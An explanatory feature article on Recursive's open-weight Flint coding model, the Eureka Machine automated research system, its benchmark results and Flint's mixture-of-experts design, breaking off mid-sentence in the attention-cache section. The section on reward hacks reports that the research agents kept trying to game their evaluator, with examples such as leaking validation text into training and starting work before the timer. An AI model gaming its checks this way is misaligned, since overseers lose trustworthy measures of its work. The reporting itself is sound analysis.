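# Recursive's Flint, a free laptop coding model built largely by AI

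## The release of Flint and the terms needed to follow it

Flint is an AI model that writes and edits computer code and is small enough to run on a well-equipped laptop. The startup Recursive released it as a free download on 21 October 2026. Recursive says its Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part of Flint's development. The Eureka Machine is a system of AI agents that proposes, builds and tests changes to AI models and software. Recursive's larger aim is to build AI that improves itself, and it calls Flint its starting point.

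Recursive's announcement on its website, *Introducing Flint*, is undated, so the date comes from the press. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, wrote on Friday 23 October that Recursive had announced the model that Wednesday. 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* for the Chinese site DoNews, gives the date as 21 October, US time.

Recursive put Flint's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Apache 2.0 license lets individuals and companies use the model, change it and build it into commercial products without paying. A release like this is usually called "open-weight". Anyone can run Flint, measure it and train it further, but they can't tell from the weights which experiments led to them or who came up with those experiments.

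Recursive intends Flint for coding on the user's own computer. The strongest coding models run on their makers' servers, so programmers who use them send their code over the internet and usually pay by the amount of text the models read and write. A local model works offline, keeps the code on the laptop and costs nothing per use beyond electricity. Smith (2026), in *Recursive Flint Puts a Fast Agentic Coding Model on Developers’ Laptops*, lists two advantages for professional software teams, which are privacy for source code and no per-token fees. But Flint is less capable than the strongest models. Recursive advises users to break complex jobs into smaller ones with explicit instructions, and warns that Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

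### Recursive and its money

Recursive is also called Recursive Superintelligence. On 20 April 2026, Pratty (2026) reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* that the company had been incorporated four months earlier, which suggests about December 2025. BusinessCloud also gives 2025 as the founding year. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) gives "earlier this year" instead, but an incorporation so close to New Year could easily explain the difference. The company was incorporated in London, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), and has offices there and in San Francisco.

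Recursive's chief executive is Richard Socher, who was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and founded the AI search company You.com. The venture capital firm GV, an investor in Recursive, names seven co-founders in its *Recursive Superintelligence*: Jeff Clune, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Tim Rocktäschel, Tim Shi, Yuandong Tian, Josh Tobin and Caiming Xiong. Rocktäschel is a professor at University College London and worked at Google DeepMind. Tian led research at Meta's AI laboratory, and Dosovitskiy co-wrote the 2020 paper on the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for image recognition. Before the company started, Clune and four of its employees worked together on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

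Early reports of Recursive's funding were a little low. Pratty relayed a Financial Times story of $500 million at a $4 billion valuation. On 13 May 2026 the company came out of "stealth", the period in which a startup keeps its plans private, with $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation. GV, which led the round with the firm Greycroft, gives the same figures on its website. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) pointed out that Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and no product at that point.

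Much of the money is going into computing. On 28 July 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a multi-year agreement, worth $410 million, under which Recursive runs its automated research system on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That is 63% of the $650 million, close to the share in the title of The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill*, though the bill falls due over several years and the company may raise more in the meantime. The budget is still lopsided towards computing for a company with so few staff, because Recursive plans to have agents do the research, which makes the machines that run their experiments the main cost.

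Recursive's ambitions go far beyond a coding model for laptops. It states its goal as "recursively self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work, and recursive self-improvement means that each version of the AI helps build a better next one. The company plans to start with AI research and then move to other sciences. GV describes the first target as a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs". Socher went further in a talk published by Conffab, where he called the Eureka Machine his version of going to Mars and said it would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions.

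Socher and GV both justify the plan by saying that AI is code and AI can now code. That reasoning is incomplete, because code trains and runs a model, but the model itself is mostly an enormous list of numbers. Nobody can tell from reading the code how good those numbers will be, so someone has to run the training and measure the result. An AI system that improves AI therefore has to choose and judge experiments as well as write programs.

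### From a token to a benchmark score

The terms are easier to follow with a small coding example. Suppose a programmer has a function that averages a list of numbers by adding them up and dividing by how many there are. When the list is empty, the function divides by zero and crashes, and the programmer wants it to return 0 instead.

A **language model** is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It reads and writes in **tokens**, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The line "return total / count" might be four tokens. To write that line, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one of the more likely ones, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Engineers call this method autoregressive. Most language models use it, though 9to5Mac's *Apple just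 released a weirdly interesting coding language model* describes one that can fill in code out of order. The software usually picks tokens partly by chance. In Recursive's own tests of Flint, it chose from at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so the same request could produce different code on different tries. Recursive says Flint writes more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip. At that speed, Flint would write a 50-token repair to the averaging function in less than half a second after reading the file.

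The model computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its **parameters**, also called weights. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion to process any one token, because its design, called mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

No engineer sets the parameters by hand. They start out as random values, and **pretraining** adjusts them on a very large stock of text and code. At each point in that text, the training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, the loss:

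loss = −ln *p*

Suppose the training text contains "return total / count", and the model gave "count" a probability of 0.25 after the slash. The loss is then about 1.39. It would be about 0.69 if the probability were 0.5, and zero if the probability were 1. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text. After enough training, the model can continue almost any piece of code plausibly, but it may still be a poor assistant. Given the programmer's request about empty lists, it might produce a second request in the same style, since requests often appear one after another in text.

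**Post-training** teaches this predictor to follow instructions. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can check it. For the averaging function, the check is whether an empty list now gives 0 and the list 2, 4 still gives 3.

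Laboratories train their models in different ways. In *CWM* (2025), the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team describes a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model. The team added a middle stage of training on records of Python programs as they ran and of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics. In *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the Microsoft AI Team treats all of model development as one optimization problem and describes building a "hill-climbing machine", a process for making one measured improvement after another. Automated research depends on much the same view, because developers can give the search for improvements to software once progress means raising a score.

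When Recursive says it built Flint "from scratch", it is claiming to have done both stages, including pretraining, which is the first and more expensive one. Many small companies skip pretraining and start from a model that another company has already pretrained. *Ornith-1.0* (Willison, 2026) describes one example, a family of open-weight coding models that DeepReinforce built from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

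A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so developers connect it to a **harness**, software that gives the model tools. The model and its harness together are an **agent**. When asked to repair the averaging function, the model writes a command to open the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes a new version of the function, and the harness saves it and runs the programmer's tests. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished or time runs out.

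Flint is a model for people who want a coding agent on their laptop. Agents also worked on its development, as part of a system called the Eureka Machine. When Recursive credits "people and agents" with building Flint, it means the Eureka Machine's agents.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. The averaging function could be one task, graded by tests that the agent never sees. For its agentic benchmarks, Recursive ran at least five attempts at each task, gave the agent up to five hours in some cases, and averaged the results. If four out of five attempts pass the hidden tests, the task counts for 0.8, and the model's score is the average over all tasks. The harness also affects the score, because a model with poor tools can fail to fix a bug that it would otherwise fix. Recursive used a harness named mini-swe-agent for tasks drawn from real software projects and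 another, Terminus 2, for tasks on a computer's command line. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only when the harness and rules are the same.

### "Helped develop" and "largely built"

In its carefully worded main claim, Recursive says the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part" of what went into building Flint, from training data to the code that runs the finished model. The company also writes in the announcement that a "small team of people and agents" did the work in under four months, helped by the machine's discoveries.

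Headlines often made stronger claims than the company did. Constantin's article is headlined "a laptop coding model largely built by its own AI", but its opening paragraph gives the company's version, that the system helped build nearly every part. WATTBA's *Gratis programmeermodel voor de laptop is grotendeels door AI zelf ontwikkeld* (2026) uses a similar phrase in Dutch, "largely developed by AI itself", and cites the company as saying that its research AI did a large part of the work. 杨's Chinese headline says that "RSI" trained the model from scratch in four months, which can mean either the company or recursive self-improvement. Other outlets were more cautious. The Turkish title of Webrazzi's *Recursive, yapay zeka desteğiyle geliştirdiği kodlama modeli Flint'i tanıttı* (2026) says that Recursive developed the model with AI support, and Smith describes it as "built with help from"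 the Eureka Machine.

The company's phrase "nearly every part" describes how many areas of the work the system touched, while the headline's "largely built" describes a share of the total. If the agents found one useful setting in each of ten areas and engineers did everything else, the company's sentence would be true and the headline false. Both would be true if the agents had done nine-tenths of the work in each area. Someone who saw only the bolder headlines could easily picture a model that AI designed in place of engineers. The company did not claim that much, though its wording is also consistent with the agents having done a very large share of the work.

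The main source on how people and agents divided the work is Recursive itself, which has an interest in the answer because it raised $650 million on the promise of self-improving AI. Outsiders can download Flint, measure its size, speed and coding skill, and compare its benchmark scores with those of its rivals. They can't determine from the model how the work was divided, because a team that used no agents could have produced the same 40 billion parameters. Evidence on what agents can contribute comes mostly from elsewhere. Researchers have run controlled tests in which agents take on AI research tasks, and the large laboratories publish records of their own work. For example, The Next Web's May article mentions an OpenAI report that its model GPT-5.5 developed a method that raised the speed of generating tokens by more than 20%. There is also theoretical work on whether AI that helps build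 AI would make progress faster and faster or bring less improvement with each round, a question that no single model can settle.

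## How Recursive's automated research system works and what it achieved in tests

Recursive published test results for its research system on 11 June, four months before it released Flint. Its article, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), reports record results on three benchmarks. Two involve training a small language model, and the third involves speeding up programs for graphics chips. Richard Socher presented the system as version 0.1 of the Eureka Machine, according to Loop Daily (2026), an AI agent news digest. The June results are easier to judge than Flint because each has a published task, an earlier record to beat and a single numerical score.

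### From an idea to the next experiment

Recursive gives the system an objective, such as training a small model to a given quality in less time. Suppose the current training program takes 80 seconds. An agent proposes a change, perhaps to process less text per step at the start of training, and edits the program. The system runs the new version and records the time and the loss. If the run takes 79 seconds, the system checks whether the change exploited a flaw in the measurement and whether the run was just lucky before it counts the saved second as progress. The agents then use the result to pick the next experiment. They might shrink the early steps further if the change held up, or spend the computing time on something else if it failed.

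The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already published a simple loop of this kind, called autoresearch. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes a routine in which the agent changes one thing, trains the model, compares the result with the best so far, and then keeps or undoes the change. Karpathy's setup has three main files. The first prepares the data and holds the fixed settings. The second contains the model and its training program, which the agent edits. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. Every run gets the same amount of time, so the agent can compare any two experiments directly.

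A loop that keeps only immediate improvements can miss changes that help in combination. For example, a wider model might learn more from each training step, but each step might take too long, so the loop rejects it. The loop also rejects code that speeds up wide models, because that code doesn't help a narrow one, even though the two changes together might have set a record.

Recursive's system pursues many lines of research at once, so one group of agents can keep working on the wide model while another writes faster code. It also keeps useful context from earlier experiments. Agents need this record because a language model retains nothing between sessions except what its software puts back into its input. Without it, they would keep retrying failed ideas. When several lines look promising, the system combines them and tests the combination. The combination needs its own test because gains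 often overlap. If one change saves 1 second and another saves 1.5, the two together might save 2.5 seconds, or barely more than 1.5 if both fix the same weakness.

In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk with the same title as the June article, Socher (2026) described the system as inspired by evolution, with competing hypotheses and experiments to choose between them. The article refers to "open-ended algorithms", which are search methods that collect many different promising solutions instead of refining only the current best one. Such a search can return to a less favored branch later, but it takes more computing because most branches produce nothing useful.

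### Reward hacks and lucky runs

A reward hack is a change that raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Developers usually grade a small model by its loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. An agent could lower that loss by adding the validation text to the training data, without making the model any better at other text. In a timed test, an agent could also do part of the work before the clock starts.

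These hacks turned up in practice. Recursive's report admits that the system kept trying to game its own evaluator, so hardening the evaluator became part of the loop. Loop Daily considers this admission the most important sentence in the report. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that tries many changes and keeps whatever raises the score will eventually find a loophole if one exists. Recursive also found minor reward hacks in the best solution from a community of other people and agents, and removed them before comparing results.

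An automated checker can apply a rule about what counts as a hack, but people have to write the rule, and it isn't always obvious where to draw the line. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the successive records in the NanoGPT Speedrun, one of Recursive's three benchmarks. One record, which cut the time from 67.8 to 67.56 seconds, came from ruling out impossible next tokens only while the model is being graded. It is listed as a legitimate record, although the model learns nothing from the change during training.

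Luck can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so the same program gives a slightly different loss each time. Developers control these random choices with a number called a seed. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes, and chance alone moves the score with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best of the 100 will look about 0.0025 better than the original. A loop that kept the best result each time would show steady progress even though the program wasn't improving.

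The remedy is to run the winner again with new seeds. Its average then settles near the true effect, and averaging ten runs cuts the uncertainty to about a third of a single run's (the standard deviation divided by √10). Repeated runs take time, so a research system has to choose between testing more ideas once and testing fewer ideas repeatedly. Recursive says it picked benchmarks with relatively low variance, which reduces the number of repeat runs needed.

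### NanoChat: the best model in five minutes

The benchmark that Recursive calls NanoChat Autoresearch comes from Karpathy's setup. A program gets five minutes to train a small language model on one graphics chip, and the result is the model's validation loss in bits per byte. The formula is:

bits per byte = (sum of −ln *p* over all tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

As before, *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss into bits. The line "return total / count" has 20 characters, or 20 bytes. If the model's losses on its four tokens add up to 13, the score is 13 ÷ (0.693 × 20), or about 0.94. A lower score is better. Researchers divide by bytes rather than tokens because models can split text into tokens of different lengths, and a model with long tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

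Recursive's main rival here was autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents jointly improved on Karpathy's program. Recursive removed the reward hacks from the project's best solution, ran it with ten random seeds, and got an average of 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's own system started from the same program as Karpathy's agent and reached 0.9109.

The difference of 0.0263 is a reduction of 2.8%. A million bytes of similar text would compress to about 117,000 bytes with the community's model and 114,000 with Recursive's. Recursive also reports that its solution reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as the community's best solution.

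The system searched on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Recursive then moved the solution to a newer B200 for the comparison. Scores from the two chips would not be comparable, because a faster chip gets through more training in five minutes. The five-minute limit applies to each training run, not to the whole search. A company with a large computing budget can run far more experiments than volunteers can, so we can't tell from the result whether Recursive's system searches more efficiently or just ran more experiments.

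Karpathy's starting program was already well tuned, so it was unclear how much of the final score was due to the agents. Recursive therefore ran the system again from a much weaker program, a plain Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained with a common method called AdamW. That program scored 1.059 bits per byte on a B200. The system lowered the score to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's 0.9372.

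This is impressive as engineering, since the agents assembled a competitive training program from a basic one. But the run ended 0.0235 behind the one that began from Karpathy's program, a gap almost as large as the one between Recursive's best result and the community's. Recursive also cautions that the language models driving the agents may already have known many public techniques, including ones that the community used or invented, so the run doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them independently. Making a remembered method work alongside everything else in the program is useful, but it is a different skill from inventing the method.

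### A lookup table for short phrases

The best solutions combined many changes, including to the model's design, the optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights) and the settings of the software that prepares the program to run. Recursive says one of the largest gains came from a richer "short-context memory". The system gave the model tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens and mixed their contents into a part of the model called attention.

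Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a value, which holds the information that the token can pass on. To make a prediction, the model averages the earlier tokens' values, weighted by how relevant each token is. Karpathy's program already used value embeddings, which come from a table with one row of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. They bring information about a token's identity directly into the attention step.

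A single token is often little help in predicting the next one. In "return total / count", the slash alone could precede almost anything, but "total /" makes "count" more likely, and "return total /" makes it more likely still. Engineers call a pair of neighbouring tokens a bigram and a run of three a trigram. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples, too many for a table to give each its own row.

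Hashing gets around this. A fixed formula, the hash, turns any pair or triple into a row number within a table of manageable size. In a simplified form, the new value for a token at position *i* is:

new value = old value + *a* × T₁[token *i*] + *b* × T₂[hash of the last two tokens] + *c* × T₃[hash of the last three tokens]

T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the tables, and training adjusts their contents and the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. If T₂ has a million rows, about 100 possible pairs share each row. This does less harm than it might seem, because most pairs almost never occur in real text, and the model can learn to rely less on a table that gives muddled information.

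The tables suit a five-minute contest because the chip only has to fetch a single row to use one, which takes much less computing than multiplying by a large grid of weights. The model can pick up common phrases with little extra work, which leaves more of its few minutes of training for harder patterns.

Other people had used most of the ingredients before. An early 2025 version of *modded-nanogpt*, the public code repository for the NanoGPT Speedrun, listed extra embeddings mixed into the attention values and credited work from 2024 as the inspiration. Brunborg's list includes a later record, "Bigram Hash Embedding", which cut the speedrun time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds well before the record that Recursive set out to beat in June. Recursive's gain is still real, but the similarity suggests that the system's strength lay in extending and combining known methods, which is also how most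 human contestants make progress on these benchmarks.

### The NanoGPT Speedrun: the same quality in less time

The speedrun reverses the NanoChat task by fixing the quality and measuring the time. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model until its average loss on validation text is 3.28 or lower. By the formula −ln *p*, a loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 3.8%.

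*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest back to a program by Karpathy that took the equivalent of 45 minutes. Volunteers had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds some months later. By June 2026 the record was 79.7 seconds. Recursive's system reached 77.5 seconds, which was 2.2 seconds (2.8%) faster.

A saving of 2.8% is larger than most on Brunborg's list since the start of 2025, though the bigram table alone saved 5.3%. Three Yale students report in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) that they cut 0.6 seconds from the record in May, after dozens of failed experiments. Their change to the attention mechanism let the model learn more from each training step, so they could leave out 30 steps and still reach the required loss.

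To guard against lucky runs, the speedrun's rules require contestants to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that their program's true average loss is no higher than 3.28. (This *p* is the probability of getting an average that low by luck if the true loss were 3.28, and is unrelated to the *p* in the loss formula.) Suppose a program's runs average 3.2785, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. With four runs, the uncertainty of that average is 0.0015 ÷ √4 = 0.00075. The average is below the target by only twice that amount, which gives a p of about 0.07, so the program fails. With ten runs, the uncertainty falls to 0.00047 and p to about 0.006, so the program passes.

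In July, when Amazon announced its deal with Recursive, Socher said the system could "outperform years of human optimization". That is true in the sense that the system took 2.2 seconds off a record people had spent two years lowering. But volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds, so the result doesn't show that the system could match those years of work by itself.

Agents had still improved a lot. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, a test from 2025, agents were given the code of one speedrun record and had to reproduce the next record. They struggled even with detailed hints.

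### SOL-ExecBench: how close code gets to the hardware's limit

The remaining benchmark is about kernels and involves no training. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Training or running a model calls kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel saves time and electricity without changing the model's output.

SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' shorthand for the fastest the hardware could go. One limit is how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. If a kernel has to move 8 gigabytes of data and the chip can move 8,000 gigabytes per second, the kernel can't finish in less than a thousandth of a second, however well the code is written. The benchmark covers 235 kernels and scores each against an estimate of optimal performance, which counts as 1.0.

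The previous best average was 0.699, and Recursive's system reached 0.754. Recursive describes this as an 18% reduction in the gap to the optimum, which follows from the scores:

- gap before: 1.0 − 0.699 = 0.301
- gap after: 1.0 − 0.754 = 0.246
- reduction: (0.301 − 0.246) ÷ 0.301 = 0.183, or about 18%

The same result is a rise of 0.055 points, or about 8% of the earlier score. Measuring the gap is reasonable for this task because improvements get harder as a kernel approaches the limit, but closing 18% of the gap doesn't mean that the kernels run 18% faster. The new average could come from small improvements to all 235 kernels, or from 13 kernels going from 0 to 1 while the others stayed the same. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the top score is an estimate that real code might never reach.

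### Outside checks on the results

Recursive released artifacts from its runs so that others could inspect and build on the solutions. No outside group appears to have published a full replication of the three results. The NanoChat and kernel figures therefore rest on Recursive's own measurements, including the rival solution's NanoChat score, since Recursive cleaned up and ran that solution itself.

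The speedrun offers a better chance of an independent check, because Keller Jordan, who maintains the contest, validates new records. On the day Recursive published its results, Wang (2026) posted a slightly faster time of 77.34 seconds for its system, with a link to the contest's repository. But neither 77.5 nor 77.34 appears on Brunborg's list from October, where the record goes from 79.68 seconds to 79.2 and then to 76.26. The list doesn't say who made each change, so some of Recursive's ideas may have entered it in a different form or with a different time. There is no good evidence that the contest accepted Recursive's result as an official record.

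Because the margin is only 2.2 seconds, the way each run is timed matters more than usual. An older record on Brunborg's list rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds solely because the contest changed how it measured time, and then to 180.8 with a newer version of the underlying software. A fair comparison has to run both programs on the same machines with the same software. Recursive's time could be accurate on its own equipment and still differ on the contest's.

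By late October other contestants had cut the record to 39.9 seconds, and Herman Brunborg then cut it to 6.7. He used processors that had been mostly idle to build a large lookup table of which tokens follow which short phrases in 37 billion tokens of text, and gave the model the most common continuations as hints. This takes the idea behind the bigram and trigram tables much further. Recursive's system had begun to explore this approach in its June search, but found a solution only slightly better than the best one known at the time.

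### Research without a quick score

Recursive chose the three benchmarks for their practical importance and fast feedback. They have clear metrics, and Recursive could strengthen the evaluators against reward hacks. At five minutes per run, a single chip can complete 288 NanoChat experiments a day. The June results are good evidence that testing hundreds of guesses and discarding most of them works very well under these conditions.

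Full-scale model training allows far fewer attempts, so developers have to test ideas on small models, and the gains may not carry over. For example, a table of common phrases greatly helps a model that trains for five minutes, but a large model that trains for weeks has time to learn the same phrases without it. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, considers public leaderboards especially useful as evidence when the task resembles real AI research, such as pretraining a language model. The speedrun fits that description. Even so, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports on agents attempting a version of the speedrun, expresses no "strong conviction" that the resulting methods would scale or find a use in real training.

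People also chose the goals for these benchmarks. Karpathy decided that bits per byte after five minutes was worth improving, and the speedrun's organizers set the target of 3.28. The agents only had to improve the results. Much of research consists of deciding what to measure, which a test can't do. For example, a test can confirm that the function that averages a list now returns 0 for an empty list, but it can't show whether returning 0 was wise, since a real average of 0 would look the same.

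The June system improved small models and kernels but not itself, and in his talk Socher likewise distinguishes short autoresearch runs from research systems that improve themselves. Flint was a harder test because training hundreds of complete 40-billion-parameter models to find the best one would have been too expensive. Recursive instead chose a design that it "projected" would give the best combination of speed and coding ability.

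## How Flint's mixture-of-experts design suits a laptop

Flint's mixture-of-experts design suits a laptop because the model stores many parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. A laptop's memory can hold a fairly large model, but its chip takes a long time to read all of it, and the laptop's one user waits for one answer at a time.

### One token's path through Flint

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms the result. A dense model runs the whole feed-forward network for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many small ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

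Flint 1.1 has 49 layers, according to Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026), which summarizes the model card. Two are dense. Each of the other 47 has 256 routed experts, six of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. 杨 gives the same numbers of experts for the original Flint, as expected, since version 1.1 changed the post-training.

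When Flint has to predict "count" in "return total / count", it looks up the slash in a table with one row for each of the 150,144 tokens in its vocabulary. The row is a list of numbers, *h*, which each layer then changes. The list is probably about 2,000 numbers long. The model card counts 2.5 billion active parameters with the output layer and 2.2 billion without it, and the difference of 0.3 billion divided by 150,144 rows is about 2,000.

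After the attention step, the router computes a score for each of the layer's 256 experts:

score of expert *i*: sᵢ = rᵢ · *h*

Here rᵢ is a list of learned numbers for expert *i*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The software keeps the six highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

weight of expert *i*: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the six chosen experts)

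If the six scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.34, 0.21, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. The six experts and the shared expert then process *h*, and the layer adds up the results:

new *h* = *h* + shared(*h*) + g₁E₁(*h*) + g₂E₂(*h*) + … + g₆E₆(*h*)

E₁ to E₆ are the chosen experts. This is the common pattern, though models differ in details such as whether the software computes the weights before or after it discards the other 250 scores.

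The next layer has its own router and 256 experts. By the end, the slash has gone through 47 × 6 = 282 routed experts out of 12,032. The output layer turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "count" should get a high one. The next token goes through a different set of experts. Each layer's router picks six of 256, which it can do in about 370 billion ways.

The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects such as Python or arithmetic. Training adjusts the routers and the experts together, and people often can't make sense of how the work ends up divided. Developers also have to stop a router from sending most tokens to the same few experts, because the others would take up memory and learn very little.

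The published counts also give the rough size of an expert. Flint has 39.8 billion parameters, and processing the slash used 2.5 billion of them. Nearly all of the other 37.3 billion are in the 11,750 routed experts that didn't run, so each expert has about 3.2 million parameters. The 282 experts that did run have about 0.9 billion in total. The remaining 1.6 billion active parameters are in the parts that every token uses, such as attention, the shared experts and the output layer. So the routed experts hold about 95% of the model's parameters but only a little over a third of those used for any one token.

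### Total parameters set the memory

The memory needed for the weights depends on all the parameters:

memory in gigabytes = total parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train and publish models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision Flint takes up 79.6 GB, too much for most laptops. At 4 bits it would take 19.9 GB, though real files are somewhat larger because some parts stay at higher precision. Local Model Watch measured an average of 4.71 bits per parameter in a four-bit file of Flint 1.1, or about 23.4 GB. It adds 20% for working memory, for a total of about 28 GB. A laptop with 32 GB of memory can barely fit that alongside an editor and a browser. The M4 Pro laptop in 杨's report had 48 GB.

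Keeping all 12,032 experts in memory avoids slow reads from the drive, even though a token needs only 282 of them. Each layer's router picks six experts only when it runs, and the next token will probably need different ones. If the experts stayed on a drive that delivers 5 GB per second, each token would require reading 282 experts, or about 0.45 GB at 4 bits, so the drive alone would limit Flint to about 11 tokens per second. Keeping the most popular experts in memory would help, but only when the routers chose them.

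People stream a model's experts from the drive when they have no alternative. Stevens (2026), in *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, did this with a 150-billion-parameter model on an ordinary laptop. The drive spent just under eleven seconds delivering data while the model generated 200 tokens, or just under 55 milliseconds per token. Flint generates more than 125 tokens per second, so it takes less than 8 milliseconds in total for each token.

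Experts can also be stored in a computer's main memory instead of on the graphics card. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), a demonstration of the company's own software, describes a 748-billion-parameter model running at 79 tokens per second on a machine with one active 24 GB graphics card. The machine still had to hold the whole model, and it used 468 GiB of main memory.

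### Active parameters limit the speed

To process one token, the chip multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or about 5 billion operations for Flint. A graphics chip that performs 5 trillion operations per second could do them in a millisecond. But it first has to fetch the weights from memory, which on a laptop usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

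The amount of data that memory can deliver per second is its bandwidth. The time per token is at least the bytes read divided by the bandwidth, the same limit that applied to the kernels in SOL-ExecBench, so the speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The M4 Pro's memory delivers up to 273 GB per second. At 4 bits each, Flint's 2.5 billion active parameters take up 1.25 GB, which must be read for each token, so the maximum speed is 273 ÷ 1.25, or about 218 tokens per second. 杨 reports 131 tokens per second on an M4 Pro, which is 60% of that maximum. This is believable because software never gets the full bandwidth and also spends time on other operations.

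Several other recent models activate about 3 billion parameters. Ollama, a service for downloading and running models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 34.7 billion in total. Singh, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe Trinity Mini, with 26 billion. LM Studio, an application for running models locally, lists Qwen Coder Next at 80 billion. The formulas give the following figures for an M4 Pro, with every weight stored in exactly 4 bits:

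| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 39.8 billion | 2.5 billion | 19.9 GB | 1.25 GB | 218 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.7 billion | 3 billion | 17.4 GB | 1.5 GB | 182 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 13 GB | 1.5 GB | 182 |
| Qwen Coder Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 40 GB | 1.5 GB | 182 |
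| Dense model of Flint's size | 39.8 billion | 39.8 billion | 19.9 GB | 19.9 GB | 14 |

The dense model needs the same memory as Flint, but its maximum speed is one-sixteenth of Flint's. A programmer could watch it write code a few words at a time, and an agent running on it, which has to read files, edit them and respond to failed tests, would need most of an afternoon for a moderately long job.

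Flint's advantage over the Qwen model is much smaller, because activating 2.5 billion parameters instead of 3 billion raises the ceiling on speed by only 20%. Recursive says Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models. If those models activate about 3 billion parameters, most of the difference must come from something else, such as the compression and the software that runs the model.

The design saves the most reading when the chip processes one token at a time. A server may handle 100 users at once, and each user's token needs its own six experts. If the routers picked experts at random, the server would have to read 91% of a layer's experts at every step (1 − (250/256)¹⁰⁰ = 0.91). That is still little reading per user, because the 100 users share it. A laptop serves one user, so it saves a great deal of time by reading only six of a layer's 256 experts for each token it generates.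 The laptop does read most of the experts when Flint processes a long prompt, because the software handles many of the prompt's tokens together. In that case, the design mainly saves arithmetic.

### Long sessions and the cost of attention

Besides the weights, the chip has to read the KV cache. For every token in the session so far, each attention layer stores the token's value there, along with a key for judging how relevant the token is. The cache grows as the session gets longer, and a coding agent fills it quickly by opening files and running tests.

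Flint limits the growth of its stored keys and values with a sliding window. In 35 of its 49 layers, attention covers only the current token and the 512 before it, so the software can discard older keys and values. The other 14 layers cover the whole session, which lets Flint use a function definition it read 100,000 tokens earlier.

Flint also keeps few keys and values per token. Each layer makes 32 comparisons in parallel, called query heads, but they share four sets of keys and values. Each set has 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so a layer stores 4 × 2 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per token, or 2,048 bytes at 16 bits. For a session of 262,144 tokens, that comes to:

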